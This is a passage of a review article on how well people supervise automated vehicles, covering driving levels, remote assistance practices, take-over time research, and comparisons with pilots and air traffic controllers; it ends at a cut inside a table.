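# What determines how well people supervise automated vehicles, compared with aviation and air traffic control

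## Who supervises automated vehicles, and how their performance is measured

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. People still supervise these vehicles, as drivers of their own cars, as paid employees in test vehicles, or as remote workers who help driverless taxis and trucks that get stuck. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examine how well these supervisors notice trouble and intervene. These researchers studied airline pilots and air traffic controllers for decades before automated cars reached the road, so aviation is the usual comparison, although differences between the jobs limit which findings apply.

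Supervising an automated vehicle is a form of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and intervenes when needed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of the supervisor's five roles, which usually come in this order: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. A driver goes through all five by choosing a speed and a following distance, switching the system on, watching it, braking when it fails to slow for a stopped lorry, and leaving it off in roadworks the next day. Chen and colleagues point out that how much monitoring and intervening a task needs depends on how well the person planned it and instructed the machine.

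The general word for whoever does this work is operator, which covers drivers, remote staff, pilots and controllers alike.

### Behind the wheel

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond when the system sends a take-over request, a signal to resume control. At Level 4, the system needs no driver within its limits, such as a set of mapped streets or a range of weather.

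The driver's job changes from noticing failures unaided at Level 2 to mainly responding to a signal at Level 3. A Level 2 system may steer towards a barrier without any warning, so the driver has to keep watching for failures. A Level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour when the signal comes.

Safety drivers supervise vehicles that a company is still testing, usually with the aim of running them at Level 4. Under California's 2026 rules, explained in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, they must monitor the surrounding traffic, the vehicle's steering and braking, and how the automated system responds to events. They must also be able to take over immediately. A Level 2 driver has the same duties, but a test vehicle may go much longer without needing anyone to intervene.

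Companies still need safety drivers to test automated vehicles in California. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver in a light vehicle before it moves to driverless testing (California DMV, 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Regulators can also push companies back to using safety drivers. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on California freeways after several of them entered closed construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

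### Monitoring, advising and driving from a distance

News reports often don't distinguish between remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. Remote monitoring means watching vehicles without waiting for a request. Remote assistance means responding to a vehicle's request with information or advice. Remote driving means steering and braking the vehicle directly.

The most detailed public account of these jobs comes from letters that seven US companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that its staff can only give information or advice, and that its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility and Nuro described similar limits.

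In the process Waymo's letter describes, a car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene, and a dispatch system assigns the request to an agent with the right certification. The car keeps driving and working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds its own answer before the agent replies. Otherwise the agent might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions and can use it, delay it or reject it. The agent then returns to the pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the agents do not continuously watch any vehicle, and that about 70 are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars.

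In practice, a remote agent's advice can amount to permission. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo explained in a regulatory filing that its cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first and wait until an agent responds. A slow response can therefore leave a car blocking the road. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the surge of requests overwhelmed the system and left groups of cars standing at intersections. Cars can also act on wrong advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This case shows that the software's check on human advice can fail, but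 not how often it does.

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. They can also advise the car, change its route or nudge it a short distance, but if all of that fails, Tesla's letter says, they may take direct control once the car is at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The company calls this a rare last resort. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counts three crashes under remote control in Tesla's reports to the federal road safety agency: into a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a tree stump at 2 mph. These reports cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, a fact Electrek emphasizes. Without the number of uneventful interventions, which Tesla does not publish, the three crashes are little evidence of how well remote drivers perform. They do suggest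 that a low speed limit reduces the damage without preventing the collision.

Waymo has a narrower tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. In July, Electrek still drew the same contrast between the two companies. Remote driving may be more common elsewhere. The newsletter Changing Lanes names Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide as Chinese operators that use it.

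Examples of pure remote monitoring are harder to find. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet but enter a driving decision only when a car sends a request. Futurism repeats a January 2026 report that Tesla employees followed robotaxis in a second car for the whole trip, which is monitoring from nearby rather than remotely.

The distinction between advising a vehicle and driving it remotely now matters in law. California's April rules set licensing, permit and training standards for both remote assistants and remote drivers. A further state law, SB 1246, adds requirements for remote drivers. According to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill sent to the governor required them to work in the United States and hold a US licence. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi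 Law 2028* (2026) reports that the bill is now law and that the remote-driver requirements take effect in 2028. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier text defined remote assistance to exclude remote driving. If the final law keeps that distinction, the requirement to work in the United States would not apply to Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half its remote workforce.

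### The pilot's and the controller's jobs

An airline pilot supervises one aircraft, usually with a second pilot who can cross-check the first pilot's actions. An air traffic controller supervises many aircraft without operating their controls. The table compares these jobs with the road jobs in general terms, but individual cases vary widely.

| Operator | Time to respond | Selection and training | Help from colleagues | Surroundings | Vehicles at once |
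|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Often seconds, perhaps with no warning | Ordinary driving licence | Usually none | Open road, unpredictable road users | 1 |
| Level 3 driver | Seconds after a request | Ordinary driving licence | Usually none | Roads within the system's limits | 1 |
| Safety driver | Often seconds, perhaps with no warning | Company screening and training | Sometimes a colleague in the car or remote support | Open road | 1 |
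| Remote monitor | Depends on what the monitor may do | Company screening and training | Colleagues in the same centre | Open road, through cameras | Several |
| Remote assistant | Seconds or more, since the car can usually wait or pull over | Company screening and training, sometimes certification by task | Supervisors and other agents | Open road, through cameras | One request at a time, from a whole fleet |
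| Remote driver | Immediate while the car moves | Company screening and training | Supervisors and other staff | Open road, through cameras | 1 |
| Airline pilot | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Professional licence, training on the aircraft type, regular simulator checks | Second pilot, controllers | Controlled airspace, planned routes | 1 |
| Air traffic controller | Often minutes before a conflict | Aptitude tests, long training, certification | Other controllers, pilots | Controlled airspace, planned routes | Up to about 17 |

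Chen and colleagues cite air traffic control research in which 17 aircraft were the most that a controller could handle well.

Selection and training do not remove basic human weaknesses. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), skilled operators typically are poor at catching rare and unexpected events, tend to see what they expect, have trouble predicting complicated paths, and have limited working memory. Controllers solve problems well when accurate information stays in view, and better when they share it with other controllers and with pilots. Private drivers have the same weaknesses and normally have nobody to share the problem with.

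Changing Lanes compares Waymo's assistants to air traffic controllers. Neither group steers, but the jobs are otherwise not very similar. Controllers watch traffic continuously and look for conflicts before anyone reports one, while Waymo's assistants wait for requests. Pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions unless safety prevents it, whereas Waymo's software determines whether to follow an assistant's advice. The job closest to a controller's is monitoring several vehicles remotely, which is still rare.

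### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is whether the operator notices a failure at all. In a ship simulator study by Pazouki and colleagues, five of six officer cadets without prior training missed a subtle autopilot failure while a questionnaire distracted them, and five of six with training caught it. The groups were tiny, but counting missed failures is useful because operators who never respond have no reaction time. An average reaction time leaves them out and can therefore make performance look better than it was.

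The most common measure of drivers' performance is take-over time, which runs from the take-over request or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It includes the time spent seeing or hearing the problem, working out what to do, and getting hands and feet into position. The time budget is the time from the request or event until a collision or the limit of the vehicle's automation. Take-over quality is how safely the driver handles the car afterwards, measured for example by how close the car comes to a hazard or how hard the driver brakes.

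Drivers who take over quickly do not always take over well. Drivers given more time tend to take longer, presumably because they use the extra seconds to look around. Merat and colleagues found that drivers steered better after a planned handover than after an unexpected one, although they took over equally fast. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, distracted drivers who had 5 to 7 seconds to respond avoided the obstacle, but more abruptly.

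Unnecessary interventions, where the operator steps in although the automation would have coped, are harder to count because someone has to establish what would have happened otherwise. An experimenter can find out in a simulator by letting the automation continue, but on the road someone has to reconstruct the event. California used to require companies to report every time a test vehicle left automated mode. The California DMV dropped the requirement because the counts mixed routine and precautionary interventions with real failures. It now collects cases in which a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably and the test driver took over. The old count could make a company with cautious safety drivers look worse than one whose drivers waited too long, but the new one will provide less information about the drivers' judgement.

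Remote assistants need different measures. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Tesla audits a sample of sessions. Neither company publishes the results, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate remote assistants' error rate.

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, and the standard questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs to set how much each rating counts towards the total, but many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

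Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, such as whether there is a car in the left lane, whether it is gaining and whether the gap will still be there in five seconds. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. This tests knowledge directly, but it interrupts the task, relies on memory and is impractical in real traffic.

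The alternative is to have people rate their own awareness, but these ratings may be inaccurate. In Suter and Stoller's train simulator study, time pressure worsened drivers' measured awareness but did not change their own ratings. In a car simulator study by van den Beukel and a colleague, drivers who avoided a crash rated their awareness higher than those who crashed. Better awareness may have prevented the crashes, or crashing may have led drivers to rate their awareness lower.

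### Seconds, standardised differences and correlations

Researchers report a factor's effect on these measures in several forms that are not interchangeable. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose attentive drivers take over in 2.2 seconds on average, and drivers reading a phone take 3.2 seconds. In that extra second, a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres. The difference in seconds is what matters on the road, but it cannot be compared directly with a score on a questionnaire.

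A standardised difference allows that comparison by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (3.2 − 2.2) / 1.25 = 0.8

Here the standard deviation is 1.25 seconds in both groups. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen phone reader will be slower than a randomly chosen attentive driver about 71% of the time. The weakness of d is that it depends on the spread as much as on the effect, so the same one-second delay gives d = 2 among very similar volunteers with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, but d = 0.5 in a mixed population with a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

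A correlation (r) describes how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If r = 0.3 between drivers' trust in the automation and their take-over time, a driver whose trust is one standard deviation above average should be about 0.3 standard deviations slower than average to take over, or roughly 0.4 seconds given the spread above. Trust would account for 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in take-over time.

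Correlations shrink when the people in a sample resemble each other. Suppose trust slows pilots exactly as much as it slows drivers, but selection and training have halved the spread of trust among pilots. A correlation of 0.30 among drivers would then be about 0.16 among pilots. A weaker correlation in aviation may therefore reflect who becomes a pilot more than how trust works.

### Three meanings of "the strongest factor"

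A claim that one factor matters most can mean that it has the largest effect in an experiment, explains the most variation in real operation, or contributes to the most accidents. In the invented example below, a different factor ranks first on each measure.

| Factor | Added take-over time in the experiment | Share of driving time | Variance added in real driving | Crash risk while present | Share of crashes due to it |
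|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.0 s | 1% | 0.04 s² | 5 times | 4% |
| Reading a phone | 1.0 s | 30% | 0.21 s² | 1.5 times | 13% |
| Drowsiness | 0.8 s | 5% | 0.03 s² | 8 times | 26% |

Fog has the largest effect but is rare. Phones account for the most variation because so many drivers use them. Drowsiness adds little to the average take-over time but contributes most to crashes. This could happen if most drowsy drivers respond almost normally and a few do not respond at all. The last column uses the formula p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)], where p is the share of driving time when the factor is present and R is the multiple by which it raises crash risk. The formula is valid only if the factor causes the extra crashes.

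Most of the evidence on automated vehicles comes from simulators and concerns the first meaning. Studying the other two requires records of how often each condition occurs in ordinary driving, and such records are much scarcer.

### What a review across transport modes found

Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compared road, air, sea and rail transport in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*. They searched three research databases and selected 15 studies on trust (a person's attitude towards the automation), 35 on situation awareness, 10 on the transition of control, and 14 on experience and training. Of these 74 studies, 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, 9 shipping and 3 rail. The count of 10 for the transition of control understates the evidence, because they gave priority to existing reviews on that topic, one of which covered 83 experiments.

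Most of the studies on trust linked overreliance with slower reactions or worse outcomes. In a test-vehicle experiment by Victor and colleagues, 28% of participants crashed in a staged conflict, which the review attributes mainly to high trust. A study by Pazouki and colleagues was one of the exceptions. It found no link between trust and the time ship's officers took to recognise the autopilot failure, and the officer who recognised it fastest trusted the autopilot most.

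The results on awareness were less consistent. Low awareness was associated with worse decisions and more collisions, but some experiments found slower reactions after automated driving and others found no difference from manual driving. The review reports fairly consistent results for take-overs on the road. Drivers take over less well when they have little time to do so, are doing a non-driving task, or face dense traffic or bad weather, and they respond faster to sounds or vibrations than to visual signals alone.

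Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that lessons from aviation and the road can transfer to other modes of transport, but their evidence suggests some caution. They counted studies for and against each effect without pooling the effect sizes, so their review cannot be used to rank the factors. The road studies measured take-over time and quality, while the aviation studies mostly dealt with pilots' mental states, such as complacency or confusion about what the autopilot was doing. As a result, there is often no aviation figure to compare with the road one.

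Accident and incident figures do not easily fill the gap. The review cites a finding that 77% of incidents in a NASA database of aviation safety reports involved overreliance on automation. It also cites an analysis of 143 incidents from the same reporting system, in which overreliance accounted for 2.77% of situation awareness errors. The two figures have different denominators, and the first is hard to believe as a share of all reports in the database. A factor's measured contribution to accidents evidently depends heavily on which reports analysts select and how they classify them.

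The review's selection rules favoured systems that need little human involvement, comparable to Levels 3 and 4, so it provides less evidence about Level 2 drivers, who have to watch continuously. The rules also excluded studies of air traffic controllers, the operators whose work most resembles supervising a fleet.

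## The time available to respond

Most research on how much time operators need concerns drivers of Level 3 vehicles who receive a take-over request. If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) issues the request 210 metres before a blocked lane, the time budget is 7 seconds, whatever the driver is doing. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 2 seconds has a short take-over time but poor take-over quality.

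Urgency is broader than the time budget. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) rated urgency as high if a collision was 8 seconds away or less, or if the experimenter had told participants to respond as fast as possible. They rated urgency as medium if the time budget was between 8 and 15 seconds or there was a possible conflict with other road users, and as low if a collision was at least 15 seconds away or not foreseeable. A short time budget does not always mean high urgency, because on an empty, straight road the automation may reach its limit within seconds with no risk of collision.

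### From noticing to acting

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed 83 articles on take-overs. In their account, three processes start when the driver notices the request or the hazard, and they run largely in parallel:

- The eyes return to the road and scan it.
- The hands and feet return to the wheel and pedals.
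- The driver works out what is happening and chooses an action.

The driver can act properly only when the slowest process has finished. The slowest process is often thinking, but a driver who is eating may have decided to steer around an obstacle and still need to put the food down. After the first action, the driver watches its effect and adjusts.

Because the processes overlap, the total delay is shorter than the sum of their separate delays. An alert that brings the driver's eyes back to the road half a second sooner saves no time if the driver is still putting down a laptop.

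Researchers usually time a driver's response until the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10% of its travel. Reaching either threshold doesn't show that the driver understands the situation, and regaining full control can take much longer. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the automation switched off without warning after drivers had looked away from the road. The drivers needed about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it.

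### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is the broadest source on take-over time. It covers 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher, with 4,556 participants in total. These studies yielded 520 mean take-over times, one for each group of participants in each experimental condition. The average of these means was 2.72 seconds.

Mean response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, drivers braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared. In another, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds to respond.

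The 520 mean times had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This measures how much average times differ between experimental conditions, and averaging over some 20 participants hides most of the variation among them. A car maker therefore cannot use it to estimate what share of drivers would need more than, say, 5 seconds. The spread among drivers depends on the situation. Individual times had standard deviations between about 0.9 and 1.4 seconds in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, but 9.3 seconds in the countdown experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times also had a wider spread among drivers (r = 0.82).

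The within-study analysis, one of three, compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands, and averaged the differences in seconds. Since the experimenters held other conditions constant, these differences can show cause and effect, but each average comes from only 4 to 17 studies.

The between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with the mean take-over times. It used far more data but is open to confounding. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over faster than drivers who only had to keep the car in its lane, probably because experimenters tended to put the harder choice in more urgent situations.

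The third analysis was a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant and allows each study its own baseline. The table shows its estimates beside the within-study differences. The model's reference case is a Level 3 driver who is doing a hands-free visual task, hears a request in a highly urgent situation and has no other traffic to consider. This driver takes 2.15 seconds on average.

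| Change in conditions | Within-study difference | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low instead of high urgency) |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s (few studies) | not included |
| Surrounding traffic | +0.49 s (few studies) | +0.43 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s (few studies) | not included |
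| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s | not included |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Auditory instead of visual-only request | −1.41 s (few studies) | −0.51 s |

"Few studies" means five or fewer, which is too few for the test that Zhang and colleagues used to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, even if every study found an effect in the same direction. The 1.41-second advantage of a sound over a visual signal, the largest number in the column, is one of the least certain.

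The model's estimate for handheld devices is less than half the within-study difference. One likely reason is that its baseline driver is already looking at a screen or a page, so the estimate covers only the effect of holding something. The estimate also grows with the take-over time, because the model multiplies that time by about 1.26 when the driver is holding a device. This adds 0.56 seconds to an urgent take-over of 2.15 seconds and 0.89 seconds to an unhurried one of 3.43 seconds.

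All three methods show that drivers take over sooner in urgent situations and later when they are holding a device. These two findings are therefore more reliable than the rest, at least for simulators, since only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### Why slower responses need not be worse

The two largest increases in the table, 1.35 seconds for a longer time budget and 1.33 seconds for a handheld device, are almost equal but have different causes. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget with Heikki Summala's distinction, made for braking in ordinary driving, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds to take over could respond faster, but may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first because there is no reason to hurry. Someone holding a phone may take a second longer even when trying to respond as fast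 as possible.

McDonald and colleagues pooled studies with time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds and found that drivers took about 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each additional second of budget. Extending the budget from 5 to 10 seconds would therefore lengthen the average take-over time by about 1.35 seconds, but the driver would still have about 3.65 seconds more than before to complete the manoeuvre. A phone that delays the driver by 1.33 seconds doesn't change the budget, so it leaves 1.33 seconds less for the manoeuvre.

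The pattern also appears in manual driving. McDonald and colleagues report a similar increase, 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each additional second available, when drivers face a rear-end emergency.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, analysed 51 studies and found that take-over time increased by only 1.8% per second of time budget. For a take-over time of 2.72 seconds, that is about 0.05 seconds, less than a fifth of McDonald and colleagues' figure. They also found that urgent requests were associated with take-over times 36.7% longer, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Sekadakis and Yannis list urgency and time budget as separate factors, so the two analyses may define "urgent" differently. The contradiction is a reason not to treat any of these coefficients as a constant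 of human behaviour.

The evidence on whether more time improves take-over quality is mixed. McDonald and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with less time came closer to a collision, braked and steered harder, wandered more in their lane and crashed more often. They also chose to brake more often than to steer. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair take-overs. This may be due more to the experiments than to drivers, because many of the experiments compare budgets only a few seconds apart, such as 4 and 7 seconds, and there is no standard measure of quality.

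Sekadakis and Yannis found that faster take-overs were associated with harsher acceleration and braking, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Acting quickly may not be the cause, since emergencies make drivers respond both fast and abruptly. The association still makes a low average take-over time a poor target for designers, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore treats reaction time, drivers' ratings of the take-over and its measured quality as three separate outcomes.

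### How much time is enough

Experiments most often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and this figure has sometimes been used as a rule of thumb for distracted drivers, but there is little evidence for it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a Delft University of Technology review of 100 articles, cites work by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with 7 seconds still had low awareness of the situation. It also cites Eriksson and Stanton's conclusion that 7 seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real take-overs.

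Liang and colleagues propose to divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer is time the designer adds so that the driver can complete the manoeuvre without rushing and the system can tolerate errors in its prediction. Liang and colleagues estimated it by subtracting take-over times from the budgets of 5 to 15 seconds that earlier studies had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the take-over time averaged 2.65 seconds.

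The 6-second average is weaker than it looks because it partly reflects which time budgets the experimenters chose to test. Of the 11 listed studies, 8 recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Huang and Pitts, for example, tested 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7. Wan and Wu, by contrast, tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable.

A time budget can also be too long, according to Liang and colleagues. They expect outcomes to follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows and then slowly declining. They expect most of the decline to be in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or find the wait inefficient and annoying. The curve is a hypothesis drawn from the literature, and they call for experiments to measure it. Preferences also differ, and in a study by Yin and Pan,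 older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Instead of using a fixed time budget, the car could predict how long its driver will need, based on where the driver is looking, whether their hands are free and how difficult the traffic is, and time its request accordingly. This would help only if the car detects the problem early enough, since a driver who needs 10 seconds won't have them if the car first recognises an obstacle when it is 4 seconds away.

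An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. The following numbers are assumed. Suppose take-over times have a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that they follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve on which a few people take much longer than the rest. Its parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + 1.5²/3.0²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(3.0) − σ²/2 = 0.987

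The median is e^0.987, or about 2.7 seconds. The mean is thus 1.12 times the median, which is also the ratio that Zhang and colleagues found in 14 studies that reported both. The share of drivers slower than 7 seconds depends on how far ln(7) lies above μ:

z = (ln 7 − 0.987) / 0.472 = 2.03

About 2% of drivers lie beyond that point, compared with about 0.4% under a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

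At 30 m/s, a car covers 90 metres in the 3 seconds the average driver needs to take over, and 210 metres in 7 seconds. The 2 in 100 drivers who take longer than that would reach the obstacle before responding. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes and then slows at 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds. On the same assumptions, about 14 in 100 drivers would brake too late to stop before the obstacle. If all drivers were holding a device and this multiplied their take-over times by 1.26, the average would rise by less than a second, but the share braking too late would nearly double, to about 27 in 100.

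A smooth curve leaves out the worst cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from these extremes, and that their meta-analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe.

### Take-overs on real roads

Drivers in real cars can take over much faster than participants in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from data that Favarò and colleagues had collected on 1,143 take-overs in four manufacturers' cars. That is less than half of Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The data came from the manufacturers' own records, so the drivers were probably mostly safety drivers watching the road. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Level 3 customers would take over while reading or watching a film.

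In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled the largest recent set of on-road data, which covers Level 2 and contains 16,446 video clips of take-overs by 364 drivers. They selected 6,206 clips in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, and excluded cases where the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Level 2 drivers often intervene without a request, which leaves no signal from which to measure a take-over time, so Wang and Zhou examined what happened around the moment the automation switched off.

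In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often continued to grow afterwards. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

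Part of the reason is physical. If s is the gap to the car ahead, c the speed at which it is closing and b the amount by which the driver's car brakes harder than the car ahead, the time to collision is s/c, and it changes at the rate

−1 + s·b / c²

Time to collision starts to recover only when the driver's car brakes harder than the car ahead by more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. With an assumed gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds and keeps falling until the difference in braking reaches 2.5 m/s². A driver who touches the pedal and builds up pressure gradually has taken over by the usual definition while the time to collision is still falling.

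Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within 5 seconds. Their data show that take-over time covers only the beginning of the response, so a time budget must also allow for the rest. The drivers did not necessarily intervene too late, because a driver who plans to brake gently may accept a shrinking margin for a moment.

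### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Pilots may have only seconds to deal with a failure near the ground, and even the minutes they usually have in cruise are not always enough. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a little over four minutes after its autopilot disconnected in cruise. French investigators concluded that the succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

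Aircraft designers, like the designers of Level 3 cars, have to assume how fast people will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an assumption can fail. Its MCAS software could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), then examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, take immediate action to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow procedures they knew from memory. The passage of federal guidance quoted by NTSB also refers to "immediate action" without giving a number of seconds.

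Boeing's pilots had tested this in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

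The flight recordings show why a single response time would have been a poor guide. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds. About 3 seconds after the movement stopped, the captain began to trim the nose back up, but he only partly reversed it. MCAS activated again about 5 seconds after he finished. The crew then apparently used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. On the Indonesian flight, the crew countered more than 20 activations in about six minutes, the last few incompletely. On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and also went through several activations before using the cut-out switches. They landed safely.

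All three crews acted against the movement, so the time to their first action does not explain the different outcomes. Finding the right procedure mattered more, and the other alerts may have made that harder. The comparison is limited because the crews faced somewhat different conditions, and the NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. For cars, the case is a reason for caution about time budgets based on simulator tests with one clear request and one obvious hazard. After the accidents, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, GAMA (2023), made pilot response time one of twelve topics for its recommendations.

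Air traffic controllers usually have more time to respond than drivers, but they share it with pilots. Ground systems typically warn of conflicts between aircraft up to about two minutes ahead. In that time the controller has to judge whether the alert is real, choose an instruction and radio it to a pilot, who must then acknowledge it and turn, climb or descend. The warning can be much shorter if an aircraft suddenly leaves its expected path.

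## The complexity of the traffic and the number of vehicles

Seven seconds may be enough time to respond on an empty motorway but too little in dense traffic. Researchers describe the harder situation as more complex, but they use the word in two senses. A complex scene contains many road users that the operator has to take in before acting, while a complex response is hard to choose or carry out. A complex scene doesn't always require a complex response, since a car waiting at a crowded junction may only need to stay where it is. Conversely, one pedestrian on an empty road can force a driver to brake, wait and judge when to move again. For remote staff, supervising more vehicles also adds work, even when each vehicle is in simple traffic.

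### Traffic in the neighbouring lanes

In a meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated that surrounding traffic adds 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to take-over time. Two simulator experiments from the Technical University of Munich help explain what causes the delay and how it affects safety.

Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues, in *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (2014), tested 48 BMW employees on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each participant, travelling at 120 km/h, encountered two crashed cars in their lane, 7 seconds ahead, on four occasions. The crashed cars were in the middle lane twice, once with traffic blocking the lanes on both sides and once with no other vehicles around. The other two times, they were in the left or right lane of an empty road. One group of 16 drove manually while doing a memory task, and heard the same warning tone as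 the others. In the other two groups, the automation drove while participants did either the memory task or a visual search task on a screen.

The two cases with the obstacle in the middle lane differ only in the surrounding traffic. The times to collision in the table exclude drivers who crashed.

| Group | Response time, empty lanes | Response time, blocked lanes | Shortest time to collision, empty lanes | Shortest time to collision, blocked lanes | Collisions, blocked lanes |
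|---|---|---|---|---|---|
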